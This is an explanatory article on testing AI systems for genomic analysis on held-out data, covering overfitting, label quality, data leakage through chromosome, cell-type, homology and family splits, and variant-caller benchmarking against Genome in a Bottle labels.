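# Testing AI analysis of genomic data on held-out data, and what such tests miss when the true answer is unknown

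## What does it mean to test an AI's DNA analysis on data it has not seen?

Researchers use AI to work out a person's DNA sequence from the output of sequencing machines, to predict what a change in the DNA does, and to estimate who will fall ill. They usually test such a system on held-out data, which they set aside while building it, and measure how often its output matches the recorded answers. This is called an out-of-sample test, a term that also covers tests on newly collected data. It catches a very common failure, in which the model has memorized its examples. But it requires knowing the right answers, and for many questions about DNA, researchers have only approximate answers or none at all.

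### Genomes, reads and variants

A genome is the complete set of DNA instructions in a cell. DNA is a long chain built from four chemicals, which geneticists write as the letters A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion letters, spread over 23 chromosomes. Most cells hold two copies, one from each parent, for a total of about 6 billion letters.

Sequencing machines read DNA in pieces rather than as whole chromosomes. The laboratory first breaks the DNA into fragments, and each stretch of letters the machine reads from a fragment is called a sequencing read. The short reads in wide clinical use are usually 50 to 300 letters long, according to the NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Short-read sequencing*. Newer methods produce reads of thousands to hundreds of thousands of letters, according to *Long-Read DNA Sequencing* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute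 (NHGRI). With either kind of read, software has to put the pieces in order, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Parts of the genome repeat the same sequence many times, so a short read from one of these parts could fit in many places, like a piece of blue sky in the puzzle.

To place the pieces, software normally compares them with a reference genome, an agreed sequence with one letter for every position that researchers assembled from the DNA of several people. The reference does not represent a healthy or typical person. A variant is a place where someone's DNA differs from it. On average, one person carries about 5 million single-letter variants, 600,000 small insertions and deletions, and 25,000 larger rearrangements of 50 letters or more, according to NHGRI's 2023 fact sheet *Human Genomic Variation*. Together these involve some 27 million letters, about 0.4% of the genome, mostly in the larger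 rearrangements. The great majority of variants do not affect how the genome works. A few affect eye colour or the response to a medicine, and a few cause disease outright.

### Four kinds of analysis

"AI analysis of DNA" covers four rather different jobs, and a good result in one of them is little evidence about the others.

Variant calling means deciding from the reads which variants a person carries. The output is a list of entries such as "at this position, this person has a G where the reference has an A." Each entry is either right or wrong, because it describes the physical DNA in the person's cells.

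Variant-effect prediction is the next step after that list. Each of 3 billion positions could change to any of three other letters, which makes about 9 billion possible single-letter changes, far too many to test one by one in a laboratory. So researchers train models to predict the results. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes in a stretch of a million letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along it, such as how active the genes are. The predicted effect of a variant is the difference between the model's output with it and without it. The same variant can act differently in heart muscle and in skin, so AlphaGenome 2 makes separate predictions for specific types of cell, as UA.News reported in *Google DeepMind unveils AlphaGenome 2 to predict the impact of genetic variants* (November 2026).

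A third group of models predicts something about a whole person. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning in genetics* (Miller, Portlock and colleagues, 2024) divides these models by their output. Some sort people into classes, such as ill and healthy, and others predict a quantity, such as height or blood pressure. Variants in a single gene cause cystic fibrosis, but diabetes and heart disease come from many genes acting together with the environment, according to NHGRI's *Genomic Variation Program*. The usual tool for predicting such conditions is a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated, mostly tiny effects of many variants.

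The newest job is to run an entire study, analyzing the data from raw files to conclusion. This takes an AI agent, which is a system that plans and carries out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes such a task. The agent receives a messy dataset, a few lines about the experiment and a quantity to estimate. It has to explore the data, decide whether a pattern is biology or noise, choose a method, and revise the plan when early results contradict it. The answer may be a single number, but reaching it requires dozens of decisions and may involve any of the other three jobs.

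### A model that memorises 200 patients

Suppose a hospital has DNA from 250 patients, half of whom have a certain disease. A team trains a model on the DNA and diagnoses of 200 of them, 100 with the disease and 100 without, and holds back the other 50.

Every genome is unique, so a model could diagnose all 200 patients correctly just by storing each genome with its diagnosis and looking it up. A new patient's genome would match none of those stored, so the model could do no better than chance on the 50 held-out patients.

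A model can end up with something much like that table by chance. Suppose the data include 100,000 variants that each occur in exactly ten of the 200 patients, and that none of these variants has anything to do with the disease. The chance that all ten carriers of a given variant are sick is about 1 in 1,300, so around 77 of the variants will occur only in sick patients. A rule that calls a patient ill if he or she carries any of these 77 will almost certainly get all 200 patients right, if the variants are inherited independently of one another. No healthy patient carries any of them, and each sick patient has a one-in-ten chance of carrying any given one, so almost certainly every sick patient carries at least one.

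The chance pattern does not hold in the next 50 patients. Each of them, sick or healthy, has about a one-in-twenty chance of carrying any given variant on the list, and with 77 variants nearly everyone carries at least one. The rule therefore classifies about 49 of the 50 as ill. Half of the 50 are ill, so the rule is right for about 25 of them.

This is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data along with, or instead of, real ones. Genomics is very prone to it because each patient has millions of variants and studies seldom include millions of patients. *Machine learning within the Parkinson's progression markers initiative*, a review of models built on one large Parkinson's study, notes that the algorithms often have more adjustable parameters than there are observations to estimate them from. In the example, the score on the held-out 50 patients reveals the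 overfitting, which the perfect training score could not. The held-out score also estimates how well the model will do on later patients, provided that the 50 resemble them closely enough.

A test on 50 patients is small, and the model learns nothing from those patients. Cross-validation is the standard remedy, and *Navigating the pitfalls of applying machine learning in genomics* (Whalen, Schreiber and Noble, 2022) describes its usual form. The team randomly splits all 250 patients into five groups of 50, trains a model on four groups and tests it on the fifth. It then trains a new model from scratch for each of the other test groups and averages the five scores. Every patient is used for both training and testing, but never in the same round. Strictly speaking, the average measures the training procedure rather than any single model, because each round produces a slightly different one.

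Held-out data also becomes less reliable the more often it is used. If a team trains enough models, Miller and colleagues warn, one of them will do well on the test data by chance. For example, if 100 models guess at random on the 50 patients, the best of them will more likely than not get 34 or more right, which is 68% and looks like a modest discovery. Careful teams therefore use a third portion of data to choose between versions of a model, and use the held-out data only after they have made all their choices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this third portion tuning data. Many AI researchers call it validation data, but the FDA avoids the word "validation" here because it has a separate meaning in medical device regulation.

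Whalen and colleagues also use the term "prediction set" for the cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet, which are the cases the model was built for. No one can score the model on these cases at the time of use, so researchers score it on held-out data instead.

### Ground truth and reference labels

The hospital example assumed that the diagnoses in the files were correct. The ground truth is whether a patient actually has the disease, even if nobody knows. The diagnosis in the file is a reference label, the answer used to score the model. People often call both "ground truth". For example, the FDA's glossary of AI terms defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing the true state of a thing, and lists "ground truth" as a synonym.

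Scoring a model against labels from the best available method does no harm while that method is very good. But suppose five of the 50 held-out patients have the disease and their doctors missed it, so they are recorded as healthy. A model that detected the disease perfectly would score 45 out of 50, while one that reproduced the doctors' judgement, including their misses, would score 50. The test would rank the worse model first, and nobody could tell from the scores.

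The harm from wrong labels depends on the kind of error that caused them. Random error varies in direction, so more data averages it out. If a sequencing machine misreads one letter in a hundred at random, a single read is weak evidence about a position, but thirty reads of the same position will almost never all be wrong. Systematic bias pushes results the same way each time. Suppose a person has an extra copy of a stretch of DNA, and the reference genome contains only the ordinary copy. The software will tend to match reads from the extra copy to the ordinary one, so small differences between the two copies will look like variants in the ordinary one. Thirty more reads from the extra copy will land in the same wrong place and add support for the false variant.

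The same distinction applies to the five missed diagnoses. If the doctors missed them at random, a model would have no pattern to learn. But if the doctors tended to miss the disease in women, a model could learn to do the same from the training labels, and it would score higher for doing so because the held-out labels have the same bias.

### What answers exist to test against

Since a held-out test needs reference labels, its strength depends on where the labels come from, and DNA questions differ enormously in this respect.

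Some questions have an almost exact answer. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, 2026) describes a reconstruction of both copies of one man's genome, with no errors detected over 99.4% of its length. Most of the remainder consists of long runs of near-identical repeats. A team can sequence this man's DNA again, run its variant caller on the reads and count the mistakes. When the caller and the benchmark disagree, the caller is usually wrong. This is about as close as biology comes to an answer key, but it covers only one unusually well-studied genome, and a patient's own genome does not come with one.

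A variant's effect in cells is known less directly, because the labels are laboratory measurements and every laboratory method has its quirks. Whalen and colleagues point out, for example, that techniques for finding where a protein attaches to DNA differ in which sequences they cover and which other proteins are present during the experiment, so they give different results for the same protein. A model that scores well on held-out data from one technique can predict that technique's results, but the test cannot establish whether it also predicts what happens in a living body.

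Predictions about disease can take decades to check. If a model gives a 30-year-old a high risk of a heart attack before the age of 70, the outcome may not be known for up to forty years. By then treatment and diets will have changed, and probably nobody will be using the model. Researchers avoid the wait by testing on older people whose diagnoses are already on record, but the test then relies on past records and on people who grew up in different conditions. A single patient also can't confirm a predicted risk, because someone with a predicted risk of 20% may or may not fall ill, and both outcomes are compatible with the prediction. Testing the prediction requires a group. If it is accurate, about 20 of every 100 people given that risk should develop the disease.

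Some answers may never be available. Genetic data can suggest that two populations mixed thousands of years ago, but nobody recorded the event. If a patient with a rare illness has a suspicious variant, researchers can't observe whether the same person would have been healthy without it. For questions like these, researchers can hold out plenty of DNA, but they lack the label, meaning the true answer to compare with the AI's. It is still worth checking whether a model of ancient migrations fits the DNA of people left out of the analysis, but several different histories may fit that DNA equally well.

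One way to get labels for such questions is to simulate the data. OpenAI did this for its agent test problems, generating each dataset from causes the designers chose, so every problem has a known answer. Answers can then be scored exactly, but the scores measure performance on simulated data.

Some of the four jobs can involve more than one of these kinds of answer. A variant caller may work in repetitive stretches where even the best-studied genome is uncertain. An agent that studies the genetics of a disease may begin with variants that it could check almost letter by letter, move on to a laboratory measurement of their effects, and finish with a claim about why people fall ill. A held-out test of the first step would provide strong evidence about that step but very little about the last.

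## What does a good held-out score prove, and how must the data be split?

Suppose a team tests its model on 1,000 held-out items, and the model matches the reference labels on 900 of them. If the team picked those items independently from the population on which it plans to use the model, and used them for nothing else, the score supports the claim that the model will match the reference labels on about 90% of further items from that population, within a margin the team can compute.

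The margin accounts for chance in which items were chosen for the test. If the true rate of agreement is p and the test has n items, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is about 88% to 92%.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the model works. It holds for a one-line rule and for a neural network that nobody understands, which is much of the reason AI researchers rely on held-out tests. But the score only measures agreement with the labels, even where they are wrong. It is also an average, so the 100 errors might include every item from some repetitive part of the genome, where the model would be useless.

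A team can also change the population by accident. Suppose a model flags 90% of harmful variants and, wrongly, 10% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, 90% of the flagged variants are harmful. If only 5% of the variants in real use are harmful, that figure falls to 32%, because there are many more harmless variants to flag by mistake. Whalen and colleagues therefore advise matching the test set's proportions to those in real use.

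Accuracy is also hard to interpret when one class is much more common than the other. If 95% of items are negative, a program that labels every item negative is 95% accurate. Geneticists often use two other measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) is roughly the share of flagged items that are truly positive, averaged as the model flags more items. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the proportion of positives, so 0.03 is better than chance if only 1% of items are positive.

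### Clusters in the test data

Genomic test items often come in groups. The 1,000 items might be 50 positions from each of 20 genes, and a model that gets one position in a gene right tends to get the others right too. Statisticians measure this tendency with a within-cluster correlation r, which is 0 if results within a gene are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets a gene's positions either all right or all wrong.

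With clusters of m items, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, called the design effect. The 1 stands for an item's own variance, and each of the other m − 1 items in its cluster adds r. With m = 50 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 1,000 items then give about as much information as 93 independent ones (1,000/10.8), and the 95% interval widens to about 84% to 96%.

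The team needs more genes, because adding more positions from the same genes would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample approaches the number of genes divided by r, here 20/0.2 = 100, so a million positions per gene would give no more information than 100 independent items. Whalen and colleagues note that machine-learning programs cannot detect that their assumptions have failed, so the software will not warn the team about this.

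### Using a test set more than once

The interval is valid for a single model that the team chose before seeing any test scores. Suppose a team tests 100 classifiers that guess by coin flip on the same 100 items, half of them positive, and reports the best score. As with the 100 guessing models in the hospital example, the best score is due to luck. It is about 62%, with a standard error of 5 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 52% to 72% and excludes the true value of 50%.

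A larger test set shrinks the effect. With 1,000 items, the best coin-flipper scores about 54%. A team can also correct for the number of attempts. To be 95% sure about all 100 scores at once, it allows about 3.5 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. On 100 items that is about 17 points, so 62% no longer stands out from chance. But the correction requires a count of the attempts, and nobody knows what number to use if a team designs each model in response to the previous one's score, or if dozens of laboratories compete on one public test set.

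### Why DNA data are rarely independent

Clusters of similar items within the test set widen the margin of error but leave the score right on average. Similarity between test and training items is a bigger problem because it raises the score. A model can label a test item by copying the label of the most similar training item.

DNA is full of near-copies. Neighbouring positions tend to be active or inactive together, and people inherit neighbouring variants in blocks. Homologous sequences, which descend from a common ancestor, resemble one another and often have similar functions. Relatives share long stretches of DNA. Most places in the genome (loci) also behave much the same from one cell type to the next, so measuring one locus in ten cell types usually gives ten similar results.

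Leakage is harder to spot when the items are pairs, such as two proteins that may or may not bind, because the same protein can appear in many pairs even if each pair appears only once. Whalen and colleagues simulated such data using random numbers as the features of each partner, so there was no real signal to learn. With a random split, standard algorithms learned which partners had many links in the training data and predicted many links for them in the test data. In densely connected data, this can inflate the AUPRC by more than 0.5. When the researchers used grouped cross-validation, which keeps all items from one group on the same side of the split, the algorithms did no better than guessing.

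### Leakage in other sciences

Computer scientists had already found the same problem well beyond genomics. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting nearly 300 papers. They also corrected the leakage in papers on predicting civil wars that had reported complex models performing much better than an old statistical method. After the corrections, the complex models no longer performed better.

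They sorted leaks into eight types. Four arise when researchers fail to keep training and test data apart: they have no test set, they preprocess both sets together, they select features using both, or they leave duplicates across the two. The fifth is a feature that the model should not have, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing the disease the model predicts. In the remaining three, the test set does not suit the research question, because the model trained on data from after the test period, because test items depend on training items, or because the test items are a biased sample. Kapoor, Narayanan and a larger group later published REFORMS (2024), a checklist for researchers who use machine learning.

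Feature selection can look harmless and still leak information from the test samples. Studies of DNA methylation, a chemical tagging of DNA, typically measure tens of thousands of sites in 100 or fewer samples, so researchers first pick the sites that differ most between sick and healthy people. If they use all the samples to pick the sites, the test labels influence the model. Whalen and colleagues tried this on random data, and the accuracy rose far above chance. It stayed near chance when they repeated the selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only the training samples. Normalising all the samples together can cause a similar leak.

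Splitting the data before processing it prevents those leaks. If the training and test items are not independent, researchers must also choose where to split, based on what will be new to the model when people use it.

### Splitting by chromosome

The most common precaution in genomics is to hold out whole chromosomes, which keeps neighbouring positions on the same side of the split. Research on enhancers shows how much this precaution can matter. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity by making contact with the gene's promoter, where the cell starts reading the gene. The enhancer is sometimes millions of DNA letters away from the gene. Laboratory methods for finding these contacts are slow and expensive, so many groups have trained models to predict them.

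Whalen and colleagues use their own work as a cautionary case. In their data, some promoters were in contact with many enhancers, and a random split put the same promoter in both training and test pairs. A model trained on shuffled measurements did just as well as one trained on the real measurements. They later reformulated the problem and held out chromosomes. But other groups kept randomly splitting the original dataset, which came with Whalen and colleagues' program TargetFinder, and some reported an AUROC of 0.99.

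Tahir, Khan and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *LOCO-EPI*, using the TargetFinder data, which contains 217,685 enhancer–promoter pairs from six human cell lines, of which 10,385 interact. They trained a simple neural network on the DNA sequences of both partners. With a random split, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 in every cell line. They then held out each of 23 chromosomes in turn, training a new network on the other 22 each time, and the overall AUROC for each cell line fell to between 0.46 and 0.54. The network had learned almost nothing that carried over to another chromosome. A second network, which also counted how often each five-letter sequence occurred, improved the median by 7 to 10 points, which left it much closer to guessing than to 0.9.

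This is strong evidence against the random split, because only the split changed, but weaker evidence about each published model, because Tahir and colleagues did not retrain most of them. Their results also show that a score from a single chromosome can be unreliable, especially if the chromosome is small. In one lung cell line, the simple network scored 0.60 on chromosome 2 and 0.09 on chromosome 21, which supplied only 341 pairs, few of them interacting.

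A chromosome split does not test whether a model works in a new type of cell. It also does not prevent related sequences on different chromosomes from ending up in both the training and test sets.

### Splitting by cell type

Many teams want predictions for a cell type that no laboratory has measured yet. The obvious way to test a model for this is to train it on some cell types and hold out another. *A pitfall for machine learning methods aiming to predict across cell types* (Schreiber, Singh and colleagues, 2020) showed that the resulting score can be misleading.

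Researchers trained neural networks of increasing size to tell highly active genes from less active ones in H1, a line of human stem cells. The inputs were DNA sequence and epigenomic signals, which are measurements of chemical marks and other features that affect how a cell uses its DNA. When the networks were trained on 55 other cell types, performance kept improving with size, up to 100 million parameters. When the researchers also held out chromosomes, so that neither the gene nor the cell type had occurred in training, larger networks no longer did better.

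This happens because nearly all of a person's cells contain the same DNA, so a gene's sequence identifies the gene but not the cell type. Most genes are about as active in one cell type as in another. A network can therefore score well on an unfamiliar cell type by memorizing each gene's usual activity, and a bigger network can memorize more genes.

Schreiber and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. When they removed the sequence, larger networks no longer did better. When they replaced it with random numbers, keeping the same numbers for the same gene in every cell type, larger networks did better again. They also made a predictor that only reports a gene's average activity across the training cell types, and it beat every network they had trained.

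The same simple average beat two of the top four entries in a public contest on one task, predicting where a protein called CTCF attaches to DNA in a line of stem cells. The comparison used loci on which the entries had trained. This task favors the average because CTCF attaches to much the same places in most cell types.

Schreiber and colleagues point out that using data on the same genes from other cell types is legitimate, because someone who wants predictions for a new cell type usually has those data. The mistake is to take the score as evidence that the network has learned what distinguishes one cell type from another. They recommend always reporting the average-activity baseline and separately scoring the loci that vary a lot between cell types. Holding out both chromosomes and cell types removes the advantage of memorisation altogether, but it sets a harder task than some users need.

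### Splitting by homology

During evolution, stretches of DNA have often been copied elsewhere in the genome, and the copies have then diverged through mutation. A held-out chromosome may therefore contain sequences related to those on the training chromosomes. In *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* (2025), Rafi and colleagues found that the performance of models predicting gene activity from human DNA varied with how similar the test sequence was to the training sequences. They argue that even a model that had only memorised its training data could predict the activity of a close relative of a training sequence.

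Their remedy is a program called hashFrag, which compares sequences using BLAST, a standard search tool that finds stretches where two sequences line up and scores each match. Its tutorial uses a score threshold of 60, which the developers set by scoring shuffled sequences, which resemble each other only by chance. According to hashFrag's *Basic usage* guide, a team that already has a split can use the program to delete test sequences with relatives in the training set, or to group test sequences by how closely they are related to the training set and test the model on each group separately. The program can also build a new split that keeps relatives together.

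A study of proteins shows the size of the effect more clearly. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, used 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short protein chains that kill bacteria or stop them growing. They trained models to predict how much of each peptide it takes to stop the bacterium *E. coli*, and changed only the split, keeping the amount of training data the same. With a random split, a small neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measured values. The correlation was 0.575 when the researchers grouped similar peptides with a common clustering tool and kept each group on one side of the split, and 0.505 when they used their own program, Refnd, which separates relatives more strictly.

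The split also affected how the models compared. The neural network clearly outperformed a simple linear model on the random split, but the two were about equal with Refnd. A team relying on the random split would have chosen the more complex model for an advantage that does not extend to new families of peptides. This is a reason to separate relatives in the tuning data too. *SpanSeq* (2024), which introduces another similarity-based splitting program, likewise found that random splits affect model development as well as final assessment.

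The higher score, 0.664, may be closer to the model's true performance than 0.505 if most of the peptides that people will give it are close relatives of known ones. Lavertu and colleagues recommend measuring how closely a sample of real cases resembles the training data, then choosing a threshold that gives the test set about the same resemblance.

Similarity thresholds vary widely between papers. *mRNABench* (2025), a collection of tests for models of RNA, applies a 35% similarity threshold to pairs of related genes and then groups relatives of relatives as well. *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast* (2025) removes any training sequence that matches a test or validation sequence with at least 30% identity and 5% coverage. Two papers can therefore both describe their scores as controlled for homology and mean different things. Strict grouping can also link most of a dataset,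 through chains of resemblance, into one group that can't be split without separating similar items. Refnd cuts such a group at its weakest links and then deletes any training item that still resembles a test item.

Controlling for homology sometimes makes little difference. In *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, Skok Gibbs (2026) built a model that predicts which genes a transcription factor (a protein that attaches to DNA and turns genes up or down) controls. In yeast, 24.8% of the test genes had a close relative among the training genes. Skok Gibbs used hashFrag to remove 346 training genes, which cut that share to 7.8%. The AUPRC was 0.03 on this split and 0.02 in the main experiment, compared with 0.01 for guessing. She reasonably concludes that leakage did not produce the model's performance in yeast. But the model's score was so close to guessing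 that it could hardly have fallen, so the result is weak evidence about whether homology inflates the scores of good models.

*Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer* (2026) is a better counterexample, though again from proteins. Its model predicts where cells attach a particular chemical group to a protein. The AUROC was 0.913 with a random split, 0.897 with whole proteins held out, and 0.906 with groups of similar sequences held out. The stricter splits lowered the score by at most about 1.6 points, compared with about 40 for the enhancer network, and the size of such a drop can only be found by running the stricter test.

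The yeast model also shows why a random slice of the training data makes a poor test set. On a random 1% of its training pairs, 89% of the links it predicted were correct, and it found 67% of the true ones. On separate genes and transcription factors, its AUPRC was 0.02. The two sets of labels came from different sources, which may account for part of the gap. The 1% slice would also hold only about seven of the 660 known links in the training data, far too few for a reliable score.

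### Splitting by family and by date

Human relatives cause the same problem as related sequences. Siblings share about half of their rare variants, and often a disease too. If one sibling is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a model could memorise the first sibling's genome and diagnosis, then repeat that diagnosis for the second. Keeping each family on one side of the split prevents this. Family records may be incomplete, so it is safer to estimate relatedness from the DNA itself. Even then, people with ancestors from the same region will share variants without counting as family.

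A protein's family is a good guide to its function, so a model can score well by recognising the family. Whalen and colleagues advise that a team may also have to keep a protein and its entire family on the same side of the split to test whether the model can predict the function of proteins from unfamiliar families.

In a split by date, researchers train the model on everything recorded before a cutoff and test it on what came later. This closely imitates real use, where a model is applied to cases that arrived after its training. It also keeps the model from benefiting from discoveries made after the cutoff. But a date split does not remove homology between the training and test data, because a sequence published this year may be a near-copy of one from ten years ago. Researchers' interests also shift, so a fall in the score may only mean that the newer cases are harder. Later records may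 also reuse older labels, as happens in databases of variants.

### Test sequences seen in pretraining

These methods work only if the team knows what data the model has already been trained on, and with a DNA language model it often doesn't. Developers first pretrain the model on large collections of genomes, typically by hiding some of the letters and training it to fill them in. Other teams then fine-tune it for a particular task on a smaller set of labelled examples. Skok Gibbs's model, for instance, started from the Nucleotide Transformer, which its developers had pretrained on the genomes of 850 species. If a team holds out chromosome 8 when fine-tuning such a model, all of chromosome 8 may well have been in the pretraining data.

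A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), raises this concern about several well-known models. DNABERT, an early DNA language model, reportedly found the places where transcription factors attach with about 92% accuracy. The review argues that, without a split that controls for homology, part of that figure may reflect similarity between sequences. For the ESM family of protein models, it is not always clear how much the pretraining data overlap with the laboratory datasets used as tests. The review does not estimate how much any of these scores would fall.

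Whether overlap between the pretraining data and the test data counts as leakage depends on how the model will be used. Leakage is information that the model would not have in real use. The human reference genome is public, so a model meant for human DNA can be pretrained on all of it, as long as the model has not seen the test labels. But if a team claims that its model works on newly sequenced species, a test on a species from the pretraining data cannot support the claim, and a test on a close relative of such a species gives only weak support. When a pretrained model beats one trained from scratch, part of the reason may also be that it saw the test sequences during pretraining.

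The most direct check is to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with the test chromosomes or species and one without, and compare their scores. Pretraining a large model twice takes a lot of compute. An option that takes less is to test on genomes that researchers sequenced after the model's pretraining, leaving out any species with close relatives in the pretraining data.

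## How is an AI that finds variants in a genome checked?

Of the four jobs, variant calling suits held-out tests best, because researchers can check the answers almost letter by letter for a few well-studied people, and one genome supplies millions of answers. But the usual tests leave out the parts of the genome where callers make most of their mistakes.

### From stacked reads to a genotype

A caller reports a genotype, meaning whether the person carries a variant on neither, one or both copies of a chromosome. If one copy has an A and the other a G, about half the reads should show each letter. Suppose only 8 of 30 reads show the G. The variant could be real but captured by fewer reads than usual by chance, or those 8 reads could come from a similar stretch of DNA elsewhere in the genome. Older callers such as GATK use statistical models and hand-written rules to distinguish these possibilities.

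DeepVariant, a variant caller from Google, treats variant calling as image recognition. Poplin, Schwartz and colleagues trained its convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used to classify pictures, on images of stacked reads paired with the true genotypes (*A universal SNP and small-indel variant caller using deep neural networks*, 2018).

A separate program, called an aligner, first places the reads against the reference genome. DeepVariant then looks for candidates. In the version that Asri, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant*, a candidate is any position where at least two reads show the same difference from the reference, so a variant that only one read shows never reaches the network. The program draws an image of the reads around each candidate, 221 DNA letters wide. The image has layers, like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph.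 *Improving variant calling using population data and deep learning* lists six: the letters themselves, the sequencing machine's confidence in each letter, the aligner's confidence in each read's position, the strand of DNA the read came from, whether the read supports the variant, and where it differs from the reference. The network uses this image to choose one of the three genotypes.

### Leaving out chromosomes and people

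The team that developed the first version of DeepVariant tested it on chromosomes 20 to 22. In one comparison, the team also withheld data on known human variants on those chromosomes from GATK, so that GATK could not use it to help identify variants in the test, according to the supplement to *Creating a universal SNP and small indel variant caller*.

Asri and colleagues tested a version of DeepVariant that adds a pangenome, a collection of 88 genome sequences from 44 people, to the images. They held out chromosome 16 and all data from one person, HG003. Most of their results are for a man known as HG002, whose reads were also in the training data. With the pangenome, DeepVariant made 5% to 9% fewer errors across HG002's genome, up to 6.4% fewer on chromosome 16, and up to 25.5% fewer on HG003. The held-out results show that the improvement does not depend on having seen the test data.

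HG003 is not fully independent of the training data, because he is HG002's father and half of his genome was in that data through his son. This probably matters less than it would for a model that predicts disease, since the network takes a short window of reads as input and has to learn patterns that recur at millions of positions. An unrelated person would still make a cleaner test. *Accelerated long-read variant calling with Clair3 for whole-genome sequencing* reports that Clair3, a rival caller, was also trained on HG002 and tested on HG003.

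### Precision, recall and F1

To score a caller, a program compares its list of variants with the reference labels. A variant on both lists is a true positive (TP). One that only the caller reports is a false positive (FP), and one that only the labels contain is a false negative (FN). Three measures follow:

- Precision = TP/(TP + FP), the share of reported variants that are right.
- Recall = TP/(TP + FN), the share of real variants that the caller found.
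- F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), an average that sits closer to the lower of the two.

*Fast genomic read alignment with minibwa* (2026) reports DeepVariant's errors on HG002's short reads. With a standard aligner, DeepVariant missed 46,895 single-letter variants and 37,425 small insertions and deletions (indels), a total of 84,320 false negatives, and made 12,803 false positives. Asri and colleagues count 4,521,735 small variants in the labels, so DeepVariant had about 4,437,400 true positives. Precision is therefore 99.7% (4,437,400/4,450,200), recall is 98.1% (4,437,400/4,521,700), and F1 is 98.9%.

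Plain accuracy would be useless here because variants are so rare that the caller is still 99.996% accurate with 97,000 errors over 2.73 billion labelled positions.

F1 also hides which kinds of error a caller makes and which types of variant it misses. In this example, the caller missed more than six real variants for every false one it reported. *Rethinking DeepVariant* points out that a false positive leads to a confirmatory test, while a false negative can leave a patient without a diagnosis or on the wrong treatment. Indels made up 44% of the missed variants, although a person has about eight times as many single-letter variants as indels. Careful comparisons therefore score the two types separately.

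### How Genome in a Bottle makes its labels

Nearly all of these tests use labels from Genome in a Bottle, a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has studied the genomes of seven people in great detail, including HG002 and both his parents. Laboratories can obtain DNA from these people's cell lines and test their callers on it.

The consortium combines several sequencing technologies because they make different mistakes. Hansen and colleagues found that reads from Illumina, the main maker of short-read machines, had certain letters swapped five times as often as reads from the other technologies, while long reads had about a hundred times the indel error rate of short ones. For its earlier labels, the consortium placed reads from different machines on the reference genome and compared the resulting calls. It then marked "confident regions" where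 it trusted the answer, and scoring programs ignore everything outside them. In the widely used version 4.2.1, HG002's confident regions left out both sex chromosomes and 12% of the rest of the genome.

The newest labels for HG002 come from the near-complete reconstruction of his genome by Hansen and colleagues. They assembled it from two kinds of long reads, with roughly 170 and 209 reads covering each position, and used short reads from his parents to tell the maternal and paternal copies apart. They then made 38,037 small corrections over three rounds. In the first two rounds, volunteers inspected random samples from each batch of proposed corrections, and the team applied a batch only if more than half of its sample passed. Where both sets of labels were reliable, the corrections cut disagreements with the older version 4.2.1 labels from 5,972 to 219. Nearly all of the remaining 219 were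 mistakes in the older labels.

Better labels have repeatedly made callers look worse. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) reports that version 4.2.1 of the labels revealed eight times as many false negatives in one set of short-read calls as the previous version did. Labels from the HG002 assembly had a similar effect. They include 16% more small variants than version 4.2.1 and cover about 7% more of the genome. The error reduction reported in *Improving variant calling using population data and deep learning* implies that DeepVariant made about 31,000 errors on HG003 under version 4.2.1. At the same sequencing depth, Asri and colleagues counted 125,309 errors for a later DeepVariant on HG002 with the new labels. The person and the software version differ, but HG003 is HG002's father and the two have similar numbers of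 variants, so the labels probably explain most of the fourfold rise.

The number of labels for larger rearrangements, called structural variants, tripled from 9,705 to 29,131. Part of the increase comes from a change in how variants were counted. According to *Challenges in structural variant calling in low-complexity regions* (2025), the old labels could merge two similar insertions, one on each copy of a chromosome, into a single entry.

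### Outside the confident regions

A patient's genome has no confident regions marked. Li (2025), in *Finding easy regions for short-read variant calling from pangenome data*, notes that callers often have error rates below 0.5% on Genome in a Bottle samples, yet DeepVariant and GATK often disagree on more than 5% of calls when run on the same person. With no regions excluded, the error rate for single-letter variants on HG002 was around 10%. That figure is approximate because the labels outside the confident regions are less certain, but the gap between 0.5% and 10% is far too large for bad labels to explain easily.

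Repeated DNA, where short reads are hard to place, causes much of the trouble. Segmental duplications are long stretches that occur in the genome more than once in nearly identical form. The most accurate run in Asri and colleagues' paper shows the effect on the score:

| Region of HG002's genome | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All confident regions | 99.65% | 99.1% |
| Segmental duplications within them | 97.87% | 94.41% |

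The caller missed 0.9% of variants overall and 5.6% of those in the duplications. The true miss rate in duplications is probably higher, because the confident regions contain only 12.2 million of the 63.4 million letters in duplications that are more than 99% identical.

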